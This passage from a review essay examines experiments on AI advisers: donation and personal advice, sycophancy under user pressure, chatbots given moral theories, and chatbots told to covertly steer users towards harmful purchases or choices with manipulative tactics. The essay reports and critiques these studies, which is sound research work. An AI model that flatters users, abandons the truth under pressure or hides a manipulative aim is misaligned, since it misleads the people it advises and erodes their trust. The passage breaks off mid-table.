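The evidence is weakest on the question that matters most here, whether AI advice makes any difference. Someone who initially thought an effect and no effect equally likely should, after seeing the data, put the chance of no effect at about 70%. The published averages are compatible with anything from a fall in donations of about £10, a third of the usual amount, to a rise of about £1. The Bayes factors also depend on what size of effect the researchers considered plausible beforehand, and this part of the analysis wasn't preregistered. The evidence for no difference between AI and human advice is moderate, and it remained moderate (a Bayes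 factor of 4.24) when the researchers took into account what people had planned to give before the chat.

On seven-point scales, participants rated the AI adviser 5.8 for rationality and 5.6 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.5 and 4.4 for the human advisers. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words and justified its recommendations far more often. Yet people who admired its advice gave about as much as those who had chatted with a stranger, so the ratings alone would have given a very misleading picture of the AI's influence on donations.

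The most likely reason is what the chatbot recommended. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, whether they addressed it as a participant or as an adviser. In the live chats, it named an amount 64% of the time, and these amounts averaged £36.7. Human advisers named an amount in a third of chats, with an average of £35.9.

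Maier and colleagues think the model adapted to the person it was talking to. If a participant says she is thinking of giving £30, a reply that starts from her plan will probably end near £30, whatever the model would have answered without it. The transcripts support this explanation. The AI affirmed the person's intention in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it. But the researchers didn't vary whether participants revealed their plans, so they haven't shown that adapting to those plans caused the drop from £97. The £36.7 figure also excludes chats in which the AI named no amount.

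If the explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about people's ability to resist advice, because participants seldom received advice that went against their plans. Landes and colleagues fixed the recommendation in advance in their experiments, and people's answers moved towards it. An operator who used the system prompt to make a chatbot argue for a particular amount would create conditions closer to those experiments than to the one by Maier and colleagues, whose system prompt only described the decision and asked the model to stay on topic.

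The averages can also hide large changes in individual decisions. After talking to the AI, one person cut a planned donation by £96 and another by £73. With human advisers, the most extreme changes were a cut of £97 and a rise of £72. The donation figures don't show whether any of these people decided better, because someone who gives less after the chat may have been persuaded to be selfish or may have remembered an unpaid bill.

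### Well-being after personal advice

Personal advice often aims to improve the user's life, which researchers can check by asking her again later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, did this with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while the control group chatted with the same model about hobbies and interests. The researchers measured mood and well-being before the conversation, straight afterwards, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% of participants returned.

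At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the control group, who had discussed hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed its advice. People followed advice about serious matters almost as readily as advice about trivial ones. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it, and the rate for high-stakes advice was above 60%.

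These figures depend on people's own reports, and people can say they followed advice even if it changed nothing. The chatbot in the donation experiment mostly endorsed what people already intended, so someone who carried out her plan could truthfully say she had followed its advice. But Luettgau and colleagues found that people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that not all of it repeated their own plans.

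Following the advice did not measurably improve well-being. The researchers combined the questionnaires into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where each had started. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with an uncertainty range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. This is better evidence of no important difference than the donation experiment, because the sample was much larger and the range is narrow.

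At the follow-up, people who followed the personal advice had improved by 0.11 more than people who ignored it. This difference may not be an effect of the advice, because in the control group, people who followed the suggestions about hobbies improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is about. Some may also say they followed the advice and feel better because they think the researchers hope to hear it.

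The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had the user's background and questionnaire answers. When it did, 77.7% of users reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. But even the informed version did not improve well-being more than a chat about hobbies. The small effect of personal information on advice-following may still matter if an adviser is corrupted, because a commercial chatbot can gather far more information about a user over hundreds of conversations than this one had from a questionnaire.

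The trial also found little sign of harm. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety, or became noticeably worse, whether they had discussed problems or hobbies. However, a separate program checked each message before the participant saw it and replaced any that it classified as harmful. The researchers later judged that 22 participants would otherwise have received at least one potentially harmful message. The trial therefore can't show how people would have fared without the filter, or with an adviser that someone had deliberately corrupted.

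Luettgau and colleagues had no group that didn't talk to a chatbot. They found that advice about a problem was no better for well-being than a chat about gardening or football, but both could have been slightly better or worse than no conversation. General well-being is also a crude measure of whether advice helped. If the chatbot helped someone prepare for a job interview, the benefit might take months to appear. If it persuaded the office worker to talk to her colleague before reporting him, most of the benefit might go to him, and the talk might make her unhappy for a couple of weeks.

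### Reasoning after the adviser is gone

The loss of skill that Vallor and others predict for moral judgement may already have a parallel in medicine. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopy, the examination of a patient's insides with a small camera, can become worse at diagnosis without it. The comparison has limits, though. Endoscopists practise the same visual task many times a week, so a tool that takes over part of it removes a great deal of practice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a dishonest colleague once in five years loses much less, although a person who asks about every disagreement with her husband could lose more.

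Shaw and Nave's experiments allow a rough check of whether using a chatbot immediately affects how well people solve problems without it. In the second and third experiments, each person solved one of the seven problems without the chatbot, at a random point in the sequence. Without time pressure, pay or feedback, they solved 46.9% of these problems in the second experiment and 42.4% in the third. People in the first experiment who never had a chatbot solved 45.8%. A few minutes of access doesn't seem to have made people noticeably worse at such problems. But the comparison is between different groups, some of whose members met the unaided problem before they had used the chatbot, and it can't show what months of use would do.

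People can also learn during repeated use, but they may be learning how to use the adviser. Berger and colleagues had detailed enough data from three studies to follow participants from one task to the next. When participants had useful information about the AI's performance, they gradually agreed more with an AI that outperformed them. This makes them more accurate while the AI stays reliable, but also more exposed if someone corrupts it later, much as Sobel's adviser gains trust before exploiting it.

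None of these teams tested an adviser designed to question its users, like Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant. A fair trial would compare how well people reason unaided after using such an adviser, using an ordinary chatbot, or thinking alone for the same amount of time, because practice alone might help. Puzzles like the bat and the ball would be easy to score, but people might do well on them just by learning to distrust the first answer that comes to mind. The office worker also needs to notice that she has seen only two receipts, and a test of that skill would have to leave out information and check whether people ask for it.

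## Experiments on advisers that agree with the user

A chatbot's only source on a personal problem is usually the user, whose account can distort its advice much as a false web page can. Suppose the office worker says she has decided to keep quiet about her colleague and asks whether that is reasonable. A sycophantic adviser will give her reasons to keep quiet, but it would have given her reasons to report him if she had decided to do that instead.

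### Why training rewards agreement

Chatbots agree with users partly because they are trained on human preferences. Developers typically have raters choose between pairs of answers, use those choices to train a second program to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so its answers score well with that program. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which people's choices could favour answers that agreed with the user even when those answers were no more truthful.

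A modest preference for agreement among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose an agreeing answer over an equally accurate disagreeing one 65% of the time, and an accurate answer over an equally agreeable inaccurate one 60% of the time. The standard statistical model of such comparisons predicts how often they would choose an agreeable falsehood over an unwelcome truth by dividing odds of 65 to 35 by odds of 60 to 40. The result is odds of about 1.24 to 1, or 55% of the time. A chatbot trained to give whichever answer scores higher would then choose the falsehood every time, although nearly half the raters would have rejected it. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, and they reward accuracy in other ways too, so real chatbots don't do this every time. But OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o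 in 2025 because it flattered users too much.

An operator can also change how agreeable a chatbot is. Naveed and Fain asked GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, questions about common misconceptions, then repeatedly pressed it to change its answers. With no special instructions, its accuracy under pressure was 59.6%. A system prompt that put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9%, and one that put agreement first cut it to 8.7%.

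### Pressure without reasons

A model is sometimes right to change its answer under pressure, since the user may be right. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models accept good corrections more readily than bad ones. They gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. They then asked again, adding a claim, without reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. The favoured answer was sometimes the benchmark's and sometimes the other one.

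On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers after a helpful claim and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers after a misleading one. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan divided the first rate by the second for each model, and the average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. They call the moral result "directional blindness" because the models changed their answers about equally often whether the claim was helpful or misleading.

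That result may follow almost automatically from the models' low starting accuracy. Before any pressure, their moral answers matched the benchmark's only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, there is no reason to expect it to stick to the matching ones more firmly. The study may therefore show only that the models couldn't identify the answers the benchmark favoured. GPT-4o scored 84.7% on the factual questions but 48.6% on the moral ones. That gap is so large that the moral questions, or their conversion to a two-answer format, may be partly responsible.

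The results on factual questions are more informative, but they varied widely between models. GPT-4o was over three times as likely to accept a helpful claim as a misleading one, while two Qwen models accepted misleading claims more often than helpful ones. Telling the models to judge independently of other people's opinions raised the average ratio of helpful to misleading acceptance rates from about 1.6 to 1.95, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 1.18. So a user who wants a steadier adviser may do better to ask for independent judgement than for step-by-step reasoning. On moral questions, asking for independence made the models less responsive to both helpful and misleading claims.

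A view's influence on a model also depends on who supposedly holds it. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale between two options. They then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not favoured, and described that position as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting the position if it now assigned the position a higher probability than its original answer.

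GPT-4o adopted a position 91% of the time when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user, and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 80%, 61% and 49%. Five of the other models, most of them newer, adopted positions attributed to themselves only 12% to 42% of the time, and their adoption rates for these positions and for the user's differed by at most 28 percentage points.

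A false record of a chatbot's own past advice can therefore influence it more than the user's opinion does. The office worker could create one by accident if she misremembered last week's conversation and wrote, "You told me to keep quiet." Correcting the mistake may not undo its effect. When Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original answer, seven of the eight models still favoured between 26% and 47% of the positions they had adopted, and the other favoured 86%.

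In another of Wang and Koch's tests, arguments for positions close to a model's own influenced it more than arguments for distant ones. Models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards positions up to two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards positions at least four points away. If conversations work the same way, a user who wants a little encouragement is more likely to get it than one who wants the chatbot to reverse its view. However, the tests measured the models' preferences as a single number on a scale, and long conversations may go differently.

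### Agreement about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models explicitly approved of what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts (such as forging a supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had voted against the writer.

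The models sided with the writer in 51% of the disputes and approved of 47% of the harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues say that models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over the three sets, rather than a ratio, which can't be calculated for the disputes because the human figure is 0%. Humans approved in 39% of the general requests, and the reported difference there was 48 points, which would put the models at about 87%.

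That 0% results from the researchers choosing only posts whose writers had lost the vote. Some individual readers probably sided with the writers, and a model could err only by being too kind. The human replies to the general requests are also unusual. According to a footnote in the first version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they came from professional columnists and from the Reddit comments with the most votes. People who write for an audience may be blunter than a friend would be in private.

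Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis of the disputes with judgements from people paid to do small online tasks, and report that the result held, which eases the worry that Reddit users have unusual standards. Researchers can also test a model without human judges by describing the same conflict to it from each side in turn. Wang and Koch cite research in which models affirmed whichever side was asking. Some quarrels have no guilty party, but a model that regularly affirms both sides is basing its answer on who is speaking rather than on the facts.

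The choice of human baseline matters less for the experiments on people, because they compared two kinds of AI reply. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

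In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined that they had written one of the Reddit posts and read one reply. An agreeable reply raised their belief that they were in the right by 1.5 to 2 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1 to 1.5 points. The effects were similar whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and whether people thought it came from an AI or a human. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. One reason may be that the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

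In the Reddit cases, the readers' votes give some reason to think that agreement made people's judgement worse. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Someone whose friend had treated her badly may have been right to become more confident, and the disapproving chatbot may have pressed someone in her position to apologise when she had done nothing wrong.

### Agreement about a set task

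Conlon and Schwardmann reached a much more favourable conclusion about ordinary chatbots. Each of their participants completed ten of 30 tasks from economics research, such as sharing $3 with a stranger, investing in a fund or working out a tax bill. Most tasks involved real money. Participants said which way they were leaning and then made their final choice, sometimes with no help and sometimes after about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some chats, the researchers added an instruction for the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

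Even without that instruction, the chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it drew people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices typically vary). The chat reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. People's errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations on the tasks with correct answers.

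The instruction raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and the chat narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could be chance. So sycophancy influenced people, but the ordinary chatbot's other effects outweighed it. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped by raising points that people had neglected, even though it mostly raised points that supported their view. A person leaning one way has probably already thought of the arguments for that side, so one argument against it may count for more than several in support.

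Few of the experts surveyed expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to assume that the chatbot would be sycophantic. Of these, 82.3% predicted that it would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better choices. Suppose one saver leans towards investing half her money because she will need the rest soon, and another leans towards investing nearly all of his because he won't need it for 30 years. If a chatbot moves both to 70%, the gap disappears and both may be worse off. Random mistakes can also narrow a gap, particularly on yes-or-no choices. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices in the three yes-or-no tasks, the estimated effect fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations.

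The study treats people's greater certainty after the chat as a sign of better decisions on tasks without a correct answer. But its results count against this, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one and reduced errors less. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, but it comes only from the minority of tasks with correct answers.

### Why the findings differ

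The two research teams asked different questions, as the table shows for their closest experiments.

| | Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Conlon and Schwardmann |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | a real quarrel | a set task |
| Chatbot's information | the user's account | a description of the task |
| Main comparison | a disapproving chatbot | no chatbot |
| Outcome | stated beliefs and intentions | a choice, usually for money |

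The studies' different comparison groups explain much of the conflict between their findings. Cheng and colleagues had no participants who thought about their quarrel without a chatbot, so they can't say whether an agreeable chatbot is worse than none. Conlon and Schwardmann can make that comparison for their tasks. Both teams found effects in the same direction when they compared a more agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one. If Conlon and Schwardmann had tested only their two chatbots, they would have reported that sycophancy moves people further apart by about 0.18 standard deviations.

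The disapproving chatbot may also have contributed to the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, by making people doubt themselves. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, an agreeable chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. In a separate three-week study, people with an agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with a challenging one, but not significantly more than people with a neutral one.

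These results suggest that being challenged matters more than being praised. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If participants in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues did the same, that could also explain why the neutral and agreeable chatbots had similar effects.

The effect of sycophancy probably also depends on the subject. A chatbot can point out a missed deduction if the user gives it the whole tax problem, but it can't point out what the user left out of a one-sided account of a quarrel. People may also care more about having treated a friend well than about having chosen the best savings plan. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between their moral and non-moral tasks, but the moral tasks involved matters such as sharing money with strangers. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm when a question involves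 people's identity or self-image.

Stated intentions are weaker evidence than paid choices, because someone can tell a researcher that she won't apologise and then apologise when she next sees her friend. But the paid choices usually involved a few dollars and no continuing relationship, so they are also an uncertain guide to what people do after a quarrel.

Research on political opinions fits the same pattern. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues found that ordinary chatbots had no effect on attitudes to four divisive issues, but chatbots instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes did. In the research on quarrels, however, Cheng and colleagues checked that their agreeable chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so those findings don't come from an exaggerated chatbot. Their disapproving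 chatbot was less typical.

### Agreement through selected examples

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of arguments supporting the user's view predicted the effect on people's choices better than flattery or explicit agreement did. An adviser that never compliments the user can therefore still be sycophantic in a way that affects their choices.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied this kind of sycophancy with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule, which here was that all three numbers must be even. If a participant guessed that the numbers increase by two, one version of the chatbot showed her another sequence that fitted her guess, such as 8-10-12. Another version showed her a sequence that obeyed the rule but broke her guess,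 such as 2-8-14. Other participants saw sequences chosen without regard to their guess, used GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to show, or used a version that praised their thinking.

Every sequence from the first version is a true example of the rule, but none can reveal that the guess is wrong. Few random sets of even numbers increase by exactly two, so a participant who thinks the chatbot picked its examples at random has good reason to become more confident in the guess. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that fit what one already believes. Simulated users in a study by Chandra and colleagues had the same problem when a chatbot chose which true facts to report.

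A contrary example can quickly expose the puzzle's hidden rule, but moral questions seldom have a rule that can be exposed this way. The office worker might ask for cases like hers and get ten true stories about people who kept quiet and were glad they did. She would notice the bias only if she asked for stories about people who regretted keeping quiet.

### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Friends and relatives can correct an adviser's bad advice if people still consult them. In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot talked to it every other day about subjects such as relationships, careers and habits.

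People with the agreeable chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask those close to them. This gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral chatbot. Users of the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social life (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues link this to people feeling almost as well understood by the agreeable chatbot as by the people in their lives.

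These effects are small, and the result for social satisfaction needs confirmation because the researchers had listed that measure in advance as exploratory. The agreeable chatbot also made no significant difference to intellectual humility, which includes being willing to admit one may be wrong. But the chatbots in this study had no memory of earlier conversations. A commercial chatbot with a record of a user's worries could compete more strongly with her friends, or give better advice because it has more information about her.

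### Whether people prefer agreement

If people prefer agreeable advisers, companies have a commercial reason to supply them, and training on users' ratings will push models in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Many described agreeable chatbots as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have known they were choosing agreement.

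Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots: one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

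Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, but that difference could be due to chance. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions and 198 people revise emails, each with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one, an accuracy-first one and two sycophantic ones. People rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed moderate differences.

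These findings are compatible if people prefer an ordinary chatbot's level of agreement to criticism or strict neutrality, but don't want more. That level is already high. All 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot also affirmed people's intentions far more often than human advisers did. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024. They suggest that companies may have already matched their chatbots to users' tastes, which would explain the lack of a clear rise.

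What people want may also depend on the problem. Someone paid to solve a puzzle wants the answer, while someone who has quarrelled with her sister may mainly want to feel understood. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were less interested in talking to a chatbot about moral tasks than about others, and more interested when a task had a correct answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to offer the same chatbots for both kinds of problem.

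In Naveed and Fain's study, the version that best kept to the truth under pressure was also the least liked. It didn't measurably improve people's emails or change their opinions more often, but people who discussed policy with it were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who used the ordinary version. Less confidence may be an improvement on contested questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, even if the conversation is less pleasant.

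## Experiments on advisers steered by their builders

A builder with a moral view or a product to promote wants to move all users in the same direction, whereas a sycophantic adviser encourages each user's existing view. Several research teams have tested how well such steering works. They wrote instructions that gave a chatbot a moral theory or a hidden aim, let people talk to it, and measured what those people thought afterwards.

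### Chatbots with a moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, made two chatbots from GPT-4o. The deontological one argued from moral rules, such as a rule against harming innocent people, and the utilitarian one argued for whatever does the most good overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged by themselves whether a harmful act was appropriate in each of 20 dilemmas. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot.

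A single dilemma doesn't show why someone answers as they do. A person who approves of pushing the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five people on the track, or may not mind harming someone. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski published in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, the harmful act does more good than harm, so the two theories disagree about it. In the other ten, a similar act brings too little benefit to justify it, and both theories reject it. For example, one dilemma might involve torturing a man to find a bomb that would kill hundreds, and its counterpart might involve torturing him to find a bomb full of paint.

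The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability *U*. When she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability *D* and otherwise accepts it. If the act does more good than harm, she rejects it only on principle, which happens with probability (1 − *U*)*D*. If it does more harm than good, she also rejects it whenever she judges by outcomes, which adds *U*. Her two rejection rates therefore give both quantities:

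U = rejection rate for unjustified harm − rejection rate for beneficial harm

D = rejection rate for beneficial harm / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 90% of the unjustified acts and 50% of the beneficial ones has a *U* of 0.40 and a *D* of 0.83. If she became more callous and her rates fell to 70% and 30%, her *U* would still be 0.40, but her *D* would fall to 0.50.

Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on *D* than those who had talked to the outcome-based one, while the outcome-based group scored 0.98 higher on *U*. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, although the difference in *D* had shrunk by about two-fifths. They also suggest that the outcome-based chatbot's influence lasts longer, because only the rule-based group's score fell significantly.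 But the two falls were similar in size (0.23 and 0.16 on the study's scale), so the contrast could easily be due to chance.

This experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can show that the two chatbots had different effects, but not how much either changed the answers people would otherwise have given. People might change some answers anyway when they consider the same dilemmas a second time. The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group who judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, users of the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on *D* and 0.75 lower on *U*. Users of the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.67 higher on *U* and about the same on *D*. So both chatbots influenced people, but the second experiment had no follow-up, and neither experiment compares the lasting effect with having no chatbot.

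### Changed principles or copied verdicts

Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the chatbots' arguments, but people deferring to the chatbots could produce the same scores. The table shows how the scores of the invented person from the earlier example would change if she copied a chatbot's verdict on half of the dilemmas and answered the rest as before.

| | Rejects unjustified harm | Rejects beneficial harm | U | D |
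| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the conversations | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Copies half of the outcome-based verdicts | 95% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Copies half of the rule-based verdicts | 95% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.94 |

Copying the outcome-based chatbot raises *U* and leaves *D* unchanged, while copying the rule-based chatbot raises *D* and lowers *U*. The second experiment found this pattern, so its results don't distinguish people who had adopted a moral theory from people who had only adopted the theory's verdicts. The method can't score someone who copies every verdict of the outcome-based chatbot, because her *U* would be 1 and the formula for *D* would divide by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five people across the two experiments for giving only utilitarian answers.

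The follow-up two weeks later doesn't show whether participants had just copied the chatbot's verdicts either, because it used the same 20 dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues chose the interval partly to limit the effect of memory, but people may well remember what they decided about torturing someone. New dilemmas would have been a better test, because a copied verdict is little help with a case the chatbot never discussed.

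### Opinions about public policy

The second experiment did include one set of new questions. After the dilemmas, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. They rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. The policies included legal assisted dying, free choice on abortion, restrictions on gun ownership and government surveillance.

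People with a higher *D* tended to favour the policies less. Lyu and colleagues combined this association with the rule-based chatbot's effect on *D*, and calculated that the chatbot had reduced agreement with ten of the 11 policies by 0.22 to 0.52 points and had reduced willingness to vote for each of the 11. They had predicted this, reasoning that people who are anxious not to do wrong will be reluctant to approve any change that might violate a moral value. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant effect of this kind. They had predicted that too, because people who judge policies by their outcomes can still disagree about what the outcomes will be.

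These are indirect effects, not differences between the groups in support for the policies. The calculation assumes that a higher *D* causes lower support, but the researchers couldn't assign people a high or low *D*. A religious upbringing, for instance, might give someone both a high *D* and a dislike of abortion. If a chatbot raised another person's *D*, she still wouldn't have had that upbringing, so her view of abortion might not change. The rule-based chatbot also lowered *U*, which could have affected opinions separately. If the effect is real, though, a builder could change people's political views without the chatbot mentioning a policy.

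### Steering by questions

In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, each chatbot argued for one theory. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead had a chatbot argue against each person's own view. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Participants discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with the chatbot, which ran on ByteDance's Doubao model. For each of the other four, they spent five minutes chatting about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again after the chat, and 47 of them rated all eight a third time about two weeks later.

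The chatbot tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5, and it picked a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. It was instructed to hide this aim and to work mainly through questions and comparisons. To lower a rating, it would bring up the pressure the wrongdoer was under or the chance of putting things right, and to raise one, irreversible harm or neglected duties. A Socratic adviser could manipulate people in a similar way, by choosing which subjects to ask about.

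High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the discussion and to 6.8 two weeks later. Only 26 people had given low ratings and completed the follow-up, and their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, except when the first rating was exactly 5. But extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a woman usually rates the manager's conduct at about 6, but her answers vary from day to day. If she happens to say 8 the first time, her next answer will probably be lower whether or not she talks to a chatbot. The average rating for the acts that people didn't discuss stayed at about 5.4, but that doesn't rule out this effect, because the average mixes high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out.

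Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the undiscussed acts into those rated above 5 and those rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly from the first round to the second, while the ratings of discussed acts did. That makes regression an unlikely explanation for the immediate effect, although the contrast for high ratings was only just significant (*p* = 0.045).

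Teng and colleagues' check is much less convincing for the lasting effect. Between the second and third ratings, high ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly, while those of discussed acts did not. They treat this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if ratings of undiscussed acts later fell while those of discussed acts stayed the same, the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking. A direct test would compare how much the ratings of discussed and undiscussed acts changed from the first rating to the third.

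The check doesn't address another possible explanation. Five minutes of balanced discussion might also make people less extreme, because someone who had condemned the manager outright would hear what can be said for him. The comparison conversation was about cats and dogs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of one-sided questions from the effect of discussing the act at all. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for each act would have dealt with both this problem and regression to the mean.

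The changes may also have been fairly shallow, since people's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently. Teng and colleagues say participants remained unaware of the attempt to influence them. They infer this from participants rating the two chatbots as similarly likeable and convincing, but a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it keeps making excuses for the manager.

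Teng and colleagues report some effects of more than 2 standard deviations, over twice the largest that Lyu and colleagues report, but the figures aren't comparable. Teng and colleagues measured how much the same people's ratings changed, using acts selected because their first ratings were high or low. Lyu and colleagues compared separate groups on scores that combine 20 dilemmas.

A builder may be able to influence users' views without having the AI discuss morality with them. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on societal issues.

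### Advisers with a harmful hidden aim

Companies usually have more to gain from influencing what people buy than from changing their moral theory. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. The second had instructions to covertly steer the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same aim and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, such as flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

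About half the participants considered three purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others considered three personal problems: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product available only for pre-order, a product that exceeded the user's budget, and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed it. For the personal problems, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame, and the good option was to tackle the problem constructively.

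Participants rated all four options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Sabour and colleagues treated the highest-rated option as each participant's choice. The table's figures for ending with the good option count both people who switched to it and people who kept it.

| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
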